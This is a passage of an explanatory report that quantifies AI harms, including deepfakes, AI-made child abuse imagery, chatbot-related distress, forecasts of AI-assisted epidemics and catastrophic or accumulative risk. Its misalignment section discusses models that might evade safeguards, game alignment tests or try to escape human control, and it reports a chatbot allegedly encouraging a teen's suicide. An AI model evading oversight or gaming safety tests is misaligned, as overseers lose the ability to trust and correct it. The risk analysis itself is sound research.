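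Less is known about how badly victims suffer than about how many there are. Some describe constantly wondering who has seen the images, withdrawing from social media and feeling powerless, and some report depression or suicidal thoughts. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) point out in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that little research has tested whether faked images do a different kind of harm from real ones. At a New Jersey high school in 2023, boys made fake nudes of more than 30 classmates, who then had to keep attending lessons with the boys. A school in Louisiana expelled a victim for starting a fight with the boy she accused.

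Fear of fake images affects more teenagers than the images themselves do. Two thirds of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey were at least somewhat worried about being depicted, and 9 percent of those who were worried had deleted social media accounts because of it. That is 6 percent of all the teenagers surveyed, slightly more than the share who had seen a fake of themselves.

### AI-made child abuse imagery

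Two organisations produce most of the figures on child sexual abuse material. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, search the web for it and assess what they and others find. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse, receives reports from the public and from technology companies, which US law requires to report what they find.

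The IWF's figures for 2025 vary greatly with the unit counted. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) gives the video figures, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports, each of which can contain many files.

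| Unit counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

All three changes occurred in the same year. Subtracting the videos shows that still images fell by about a third, from around 7,000 to around 4,500. They then rose again, and Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The move to video also matters because about 65 percent of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category. None of these figures measures the number of children, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that one creator may produce a large set of images of the same child.

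NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the increase in 2025 came from Amazon, which had been scanning the data it used to train AI models. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of that year's reports to the company. According to Amazon, as relayed by the internet law centre Stanford CIS, all 380,000 reports it sent in the first half of 2025 were matches to known images of real victims, and none was AI-generated. NCMEC calls them AI-related because Amazon found the images in AI training data.

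Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, six times the 2024 total. In 182,000 of them, offenders possessed AI-made abuse material, generated it or tried to generate it. That is less than three times the 2024 total, which may also have included other kinds of report. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* counts just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing the material, and many of the rest of the 182,000 concern attempts.

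A jump like this can happen without any more abuse because a report needs someone to notice the offence and pass it on:

reports = offences × share noticed × share reported

If offences stay level and a company's new scanner raises the share noticed from 1 percent to 5 percent, reports rise fivefold. The share of noticed offences that companies report can also change. A 2024 US law required companies to report the online enticement and trafficking of children, and in 2025 enticement reports rose by 158 percent and trafficking reports by 323 percent. NCMEC thinks the higher trafficking figure is closer to the truth. A single company can also have a large effect on the total, because five companies sent more than three quarters of all reports in 2025.

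Repeated sharing also inflates the counts. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. But the counts can also be far too low, because someone who makes such images at home with an open-weight model and never shares them will probably not be counted.

Since 2023, NCMEC has classed 158,000 images and videos as AI-made but has identified only a small number of victims of such material, just over 275. Some of the files depict children nobody has identified, and others may depict no real child. Offenders also alter old abuse images to create new ones, which harms a known victim again. UNICEF argues that even wholly invented images do harm by making abuse seem normal and by slowing police searching for real children. The delay to police is easier to show, since an officer can spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist.

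### Harassment, stalking and impersonation

No public register records whether harassers used AI, and harassment was already very common before image generators or chatbots were widely available. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people in the country were stalked in 2019. A study from the same year, cited in *Women's Early Experiences with Online Stranger Sexual Harassment*, found that a quarter of Canadians aged 12 to 17 had experienced online sexual harassment in the past year. AI could have added tens of thousands of victims since then without a survey of a few thousand people detecting it.

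In 2025 The Guardian reported that a Massachusetts man who had stalked a professor for years gave her home address and personal details to a chatbot service. The chatbot then posed as her in sexual conversations and invited strangers to her house. Stalkers impersonated their victims in this way long before chatbots, but software makes this easier because it can keep up many conversations at once, even while the stalker is asleep.

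Impersonation often leads to theft, and those losses are included in the fraud figures. The harm from other cases can't be measured in money. In July 2025 the US State Department warned that someone using AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Nobody reported losing anything, though a better imitation might have extracted secrets or caused a diplomatic quarrel.

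The data on sexual blackmail is better, though it isn't about AI. NCMEC received 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, or about 50,000 over the year, a 37 percent rise. It knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have died by suicide after being blackmailed this way. In Britain, 95 percent of the sextortion reports that under-18s sent to the Report Remove service involved boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026). Most victims of AI-made abuse imagery are girls, so sextortion data is a poor guide to who that imagery harms.

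Blackmailers usually pose as a girl and persuade a boy to send a nude photo. With AI, they can instead fake one from an ordinary school picture. In the first half of 2026, 420 children told Report Remove that a sexual image of them was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that the figures include older kinds of photo editing. They also don't show how many of those children faced blackmail.

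### Distress among users

Chatbots may also hurt the people who use them, usually without anyone intending it. If a person becomes more isolated or more suicidal after months of conversation, that is a distributed harm, but blocking criminals and filtering malicious requests won't prevent it.

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on such users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another estimate of 0.15 percent covered signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

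0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people for emotional attachment and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. The three figures can't be added together because one person may be counted in all of them. The yearly totals are also unclear. For suicidal planning, the total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of it every week and 62 million if they were different people each week.

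OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. If its software wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users, or 0.05 percent, those errors would make up a third of the published share.

Even a perfect count of people in distress would not show how many were harmed by AI. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each had been planning for five or six weeks, about 0.15 percent of adults would have been planning suicide in any given week, which is the share OpenAI found. The match proves little, because not everyone who is planning suicide tells a chatbot and ChatGPT's users differ from American adults. But it shows that a product used by hundreds of millions of people would have very many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them.

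The additional harm depends on how many people got worse because of the chatbot, minus how many it helped. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. If they are right, the effect can be fatal, but one case can't show how often this happens. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3 percent said the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to keep using Replika, and the study had no comparison group.

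An experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, comes closer to a test. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. No group went without a chatbot, so the experiment also couldn't measure the effect of having one.

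OpenAI also tested its model on difficult conversations about self-harm and found that a new version behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous one. The remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million to estimate the number of bad responses a week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. A bad response also doesn't always make someone worse.

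### Giving distress a weight

Health researchers have a standard way to add up harms that differ in kind. They multiply the number of people affected by how long the condition lasts and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death:

healthy years lost = N × D × w

N is the number of people, D the duration in years, and w the weight. Each death adds the years the person would otherwise have lived to the same total. In the expected-harm formula, D × w replaces the dollar loss per victim.

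Disability weights come mostly from surveys in which people read short descriptions of two imaginary people and say which is healthier. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon et al., 2015) combined answers from about 60,000 respondents and gave mild anxiety disorder a weight of 0.030, moderate anxiety 0.133 and severe anxiety 0.523. Being the subject of a deepfake has no weight, so an analyst has to decide which condition it resembles.

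If one in five of UNICEF's 1.2 million children developed an anxiety disorder because of the images, and it lasted six months, the total would be 120,000 years of illness (1.2 million × 0.2 × 0.5). The one-in-five rate and the six-month duration are invented. The weight then reduces this total, and the last column expresses the result as deaths, counting the death of a 15-year-old as 60 lost years.

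| Assumed severity | Weight | Healthy years lost | Equivalent deaths at age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.030 | 3,600 | 60 |
| Moderate | 0.133 | 16,000 | 270 |
| Severe | 0.523 | 63,000 | 1,050 |

The choice of weight alone changes the answer by a factor of 17. Varying the share of children who become ill from 5 to 80 percent widens the range to between 900 and 250,000 years. If one victim in 10,000 also died by suicide because of the images, those 120 deaths would add 7,200 years, twice the total for mild anxiety. Better research on how victims fare would narrow the range more than another count of images.

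Perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement, because disability weights measure only loss of health. The total leaves out a girl who changes schools out of shame but never becomes ill, and a woman who never learns that strangers are trading fake nudes of her. Someone who thinks both were wronged can add a weight for the loss of privacy or dignity, but that weight can't come from surveys in which people judge who is healthier.

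## How likely are AI catastrophes, and how large could they be?

Researchers have many conflicting counts of scams, but they have almost nothing to count when they study AI catastrophes, because no known attacker has used AI to start an epidemic or cripple a country's essential services.

Researchers estimate these risks by asking people for forecasts, testing what AI models can do or help people do, and building mathematical models that break an attack into stages. Forecasters look at the test results, and many of the numbers in the mathematical models come from forecasters, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

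### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed forecasts are about epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

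The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts were asked to assume that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent if the lower annual rate held and 14 percent if the higher one did. The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, and probably many more, since an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count.

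In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent when the experts also assumed that leading models stay closed, that companies stop users from tricking models past their refusals, and that major economies make sellers of custom DNA screen their customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The assumption about closed models is already doubtful, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

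Respondents gave a higher estimate for the scenario with a high test score than for the one in which half of all non-experts could make influenza, which is odd because the second is far more alarming. They may have pictured different worlds in the two scenarios, or they may not have been able to tell one small probability from another. Either way, the figures are better read as "around 1 percent" than as exact values.

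OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants thought AI would not do so until after 2030. Taken literally, the survey results would imply a current risk of 1.5 percent a year, but that figure depends on whether a model that answers questions well can also help someone do the work.

### What a high test score is worth

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Active Site, a nonprofit, then tested whether models of that generation could help beginners in a real laboratory. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes giving 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models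 from mid-2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Among participants who stayed for the full eight weeks, 80 percent of the AI group completed a basic task, growing cells, compared with 63 percent of the others. That was the only task with a statistically significant difference.

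AI helps beginners far more with desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on written and computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust.

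Many people took the laboratory result as support for the view that physical work is the real obstacle. A chatbot can describe a procedure, but it can't give someone the manual skill to carry it out or the ability to notice when a culture is going wrong. The trial's participants also had it easier than an attacker would, because they didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain materials.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this step, and 12 of them completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 21 percent. But the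 notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The hands-on success rate could therefore be as high as 41 percent, and much of the failure came before the physical work, in part because the models had given bad advice.

The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors. The null result is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but much weaker evidence about current ones. A new trial could measure how much has changed.

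Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, many people could learn to do the physical work with some ordinary training. The trial's low success rate in both groups is some evidence against this, but its participants had eight weeks and little instruction, while a determined attacker could take a course or practise for years.

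There is less evidence about trained biologists, although they have fewer obstacles left to overcome. In tests published in 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have run a laboratory trial with experts like the one with novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Such research often has legitimate purposes, so the scientists weren't necessarily planning attacks, but the cases suggest that tests on beginners may miss the users who matter most.

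### How the trial changed the forecasts

Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Nearly every group overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI.

| Median forecast of the share who would finish the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
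|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. AI had already matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test by the time of this survey, so the panel evidently didn't think that the test score had raised the risk to 1.5 percent. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain part of the difference.

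Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing how the trial had turned out. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. The change was small considering how wrong most of them had been about the trial, but it was reasonable, because the risk depends on more than whether novices can finish a set of tasks in eight weeks. It also depends on factors such as how many people want to cause an epidemic and how many experts could already do so.

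The respondents' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, and to 1.3 percent if half succeeded with AI. But they expected only 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030.

Individual forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times higher. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This may be partly because they had better information and partly because they moved towards the group's view.

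### Breaking an attack into stages

Researchers use stage models to replace one large guess with several smaller ones. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses historical cases and expert estimates to convert test results into a yearly risk. In its main scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent a year.

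The report puts this at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives the assumed size of an average epidemic:

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

If the average were 100,000 deaths instead, the same change in probability would mean 850 extra deaths a year, and if it were 50 million, the lower end of Grey and Segerie's range for the 1918 influenza, 425,000. The total therefore depends at least as much on the size of the epidemic as on its probability, but forecasters have given size much less attention.

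Dividing an attack into stages also introduces errors. Suppose an attack has four stages, and half of all attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90 percent of the time, while the other half pass each only 10 percent of the time. A researcher who tests every stage on a mixed group will find an average success rate of 50 percent at each, multiply the four rates together and conclude that one attack in 16 works. But the skilled half get through all four stages about 66 percent of the time, so about one attack in three actually works. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model of cyberattacks doesn't adjust the success rate of each stage for the type of attacker.

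An attacker may also have a choice of routes. If either of two methods would get a hacker into a network, and each works 20 percent of the time independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36 percent

A model that covers only one of the routes would put the chance at 20 percent.

For cyberattacks, researchers can at least check such models against incident records and simulated networks, but biology has no comparable data. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too limited to set any numerical threshold.

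### Events of very different sizes

The newest broad forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it comes by 2035. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of about 4 percent a year.

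Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought people deliberately using AI as a weapon was a less likely cause. An event could reach this threshold and still be far smaller than the epidemics in the other surveys.

The survey also included a question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

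| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 50-death event is 12 to 62 times as likely by 2050 as the global catastrophe, but the global catastrophe accounts for nearly all the expected deaths. Even a 1 percent chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 8 million expected deaths. How far anyone should act on such a small and uncertain probability depends partly on values.

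The forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected a smaller disaster to alarm governments into imposing protections first. Governments could well react that way after a cyberattack or a power grid failure. Their reaction would help less in a fast-spreading epidemic, which might kill very many people before new rules took effect.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold, a million deaths or $100 billion. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that threshold within five years.

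### Experts and superforecasters

The best-known comparison of these two groups is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast disasters and debated one another's reasons from June to October of that year. Both groups thought AI and nuclear weapons were more likely than biological threats to cause a catastrophe. But the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

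There are good reasons to suspect that the experts overstate the danger. People who already think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying it, and someone who has spent years imagining one kind of disaster may come to think it more likely than it is. The virologists in the laboratory survey made the highest forecasts and the largest errors.

But those errors don't show that the virologists exaggerated what AI adds. They expected 30 percent of novices to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, an increase of a third. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, from 8 to 16 percent. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

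Superforecasters have made a different mistake: they have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability. It reached that level in April. Experts have also made some very large errors. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to first solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones.

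Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts in its survey about 2025 were roughly right on two tests of AI ability and fairly close on two others, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. That error is worrying because respondents to the 2026 survey rated cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster.

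Forecasters who underestimate what AI can do don't necessarily underestimate the harm it will cause. Todd scored forecasts of abilities, use and revenue, not of disasters. Most forecasters were wrong about the technology but rightly expected it to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Similarly, in the epidemic forecasts, people expected AI to match the virologists later than it did, but they were too quick to assume that it would help in the laboratory. These errors bias the risk estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

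In the 2026 survey, the experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2 percent from 2022 by five would give about 10 percent, close to the experts' 12 percent. This correction is probably too large, because the rapid scenario goes well beyond what AI can do today and the superforecasters may not have assumed slow progress. Still, much of the old gap could come from a disagreement about the speed of AI development, which the superforecasters have turned out to predict less accurately than the experts.

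### When low risk depends on limited ability

AI could cause a catastrophe without a human attacker through misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low, up from an earlier rating of very low.

METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. The review was fairly brief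 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A made-up example shows why the reason for a low risk rating matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1 percent chance that it could carry it out, and a 10 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 10,000. If the model's successor has a 50 percent chance of being able to carry it out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to one in 200. A more capable model might also be better at evading the safeguards, which would raise the risk further.

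Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Models that speed up AI research could leave less time to prepare for their successors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the models of July 2026, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

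To keep the risk low as capabilities grow, developers will need good evidence that their models don't have dangerous goals or that safeguards would stop any that do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned in training how to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Anthropic lists as one limit of its own assessment that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger, so a low risk rating for one model is weak evidence about the next.

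## Can many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Forecasters usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single event, such as an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. A catastrophe could also build up over years from many harms that are each far too small to be catastrophic. If so, stopping scams and fakes would also help to prevent catastrophes.

### A slow route to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline that humanity can never reverse. *Decisive risk* comes from one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as the seizure of the world's resources by an AI far more capable than people. *Accumulative risk* comes from smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock causes them to collapse permanently.

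Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and the public is too divided after years of disinformation to restore order. Governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

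Kasirzadeh gives no probability for any of this and leaves open how to calculate one. Her argument can be split into five steps, and the evidence for the later steps is much weaker.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI causes many local harms | Strong, for example for fraud and faked images |
| Harm spreads between connected systems | Good for power grids and financial markets, little for AI |
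| Different harms make one another worse | Some for fraud and trust, little for AI |
| Institutions lose the ability to recover | Weak |
| A shock causes a permanent collapse | None |

The hardest claim to defend is that the damage would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, though Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but most economies recovered from it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone arguing for existential risk has to explain why every way of recovering would be permanently lost. The thought experiment describes a world in which recovery is very hard, but it doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

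Another difficulty is that Kasirzadeh's example involves a large shock. She argues that a modest shock could cause a catastrophe once societies are fragile, but the blackout in her example spans three continents and would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The small harms in her example mainly make a large disaster worse.

That is a more modest claim, but it could still matter a lot. For the route that runs through a catastrophe, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a formula that amounts to

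existential risk = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − chance of recovering from it)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent and the chance of recovering from it is 99 percent. The existential risk is then 0.05 percent. If years of smaller harms lowered the chance of recovery to 98 percent, the existential risk would double to 0.1 percent, even though a catastrophe would be no more likely.

### Harm that builds up through repeated use

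*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to everyday chatbot use. In its example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a safety test that checks answers one at a time would pass all of them. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

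They argue that safety work underestimates such harms, a problem they call trajectory neglect, for three reasons. First, the harms are less salient. A pandemic is easy to imagine, and a tester can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow change in someone's confidence leaves no comparable record. Second, the cause is hard to identify, because a lonely person may talk to a chatbot more, and talking to it more may make that person lonelier. Third, the harms are harder to measure. Testers can score an answer against a fixed rule, but to study a change in a person they have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a minority who got much worse.

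Li and colleagues hypothesize that safety work overlooks these harms, but they haven't measured how large the overlooked harm is, and they don't rank it above existential threats. Salience can also favor everyday harms over a possible future pandemic, because everyday harms already have victims who can appear on the evening news, such as a grandmother who lost her savings.

The early evidence on repeated use is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a three-week experiment in which conversations with a flattering AI changed how people sought advice and made their real social lives less satisfying. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the assigned type of chatbot conversation had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness. Longer studies would help, but they require researchers to collect private conversations, and Li and colleagues warn against using safety as an excuse for unlimited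 surveillance.

### Addition and interaction

If a chatbot makes 100 million people slightly lonelier, the total harm is the sum of the harms to each person. A million scams can likewise do a million times the harm of one. Such a total may be enormous without including anything that would make a society collapse.

Harms interact when each one makes others more likely or more damaging. A scam can do this by weakening trust in something everyone relies on, such as phone calls, identity checks or payments. People who have never lost money to a scam may then ignore a real warning from their bank. *The ripples of fraud*, a briefing from the British consumer group Which?, describes a similar effect on shopping, where bad experiences with unfamiliar websites make people hesitant, which makes it harder for honest new businesses to compete.

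An example with invented numbers shows how interaction can create a threshold. A town gets 1,000 genuine calls a day from numbers that residents don't recognise. Each is worth $3 to the person who answers and $20 to other people, for example because a health worker's warning stops someone from infecting the neighbours. Scam calls look the same on the screen, and answering one costs $1 on average. Residents gain $3,000 a day from the genuine calls, so once there are more than 3,000 scam calls a day, answering unknown numbers costs them more than they gain and they stop doing it.

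| Scam calls per day | Do people answer? | Money stolen | Value of missed genuine calls | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 2,900 | Yes | $2,900 | $0 | $2,900 |
| 3,100 | No | $0 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| 6,000 | No | $0 | $23,000 | $23,000 |

When the number of scam calls rises by 7 percent, from 2,900 to 3,100, the harm rises almost eightfold. The jump comes from the $20 that each genuine call is worth to other people, which residents ignore when deciding whether to answer. Fraud losses meanwhile fall to zero, so anyone who looked only at them would think the town had solved its problem.

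In a real town, people would stop answering at different points, so the harm would rise gradually instead of jumping. It would also stop growing once nobody answered. The town would have lost a useful service, but it would collapse only if that loss caused something more important to fail.

### Has fraud already damaged trust?

Americans may already have passed such a threshold with their phones. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) reports that eight in ten of the 10,211 adults surveyed that July said they generally didn't answer such calls, though most of them did check their voicemail. Fear of scams is one possible reason, but Pew couldn't separate it from others, such as call-blocking technology and daily routines.

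Unanswered calls were a problem during Covid-19, when health workers phoned infected people and anyone they might have infected. In *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020*, Lash, Moonan and colleagues (2021) found that in two thirds of 74,185 cases from 14 health departments, staff either couldn't reach the infected person or learned of no contacts. In Chicago, health workers completed only 48 percent of their calls to people who might have been exposed. In *Community-engaged COVID-19 contact tracing initiative in Chicago*, Kim, McWhirter and colleagues (2026) suggest that phone fraud and telemarketing had made people reluctant to pick up.

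If they are right, ordinary fraud weakened the response to a disaster that killed millions, which is the kind of interaction Kasirzadeh's argument depends on. But none of these researchers measured how much of the problem fraud caused. Health departments were also overwhelmed, some phone numbers were wrong, and some people avoided the call because they distrusted the government or feared quarantine. The calls also took place before voice cloning was cheap, so they can't show what AI adds.

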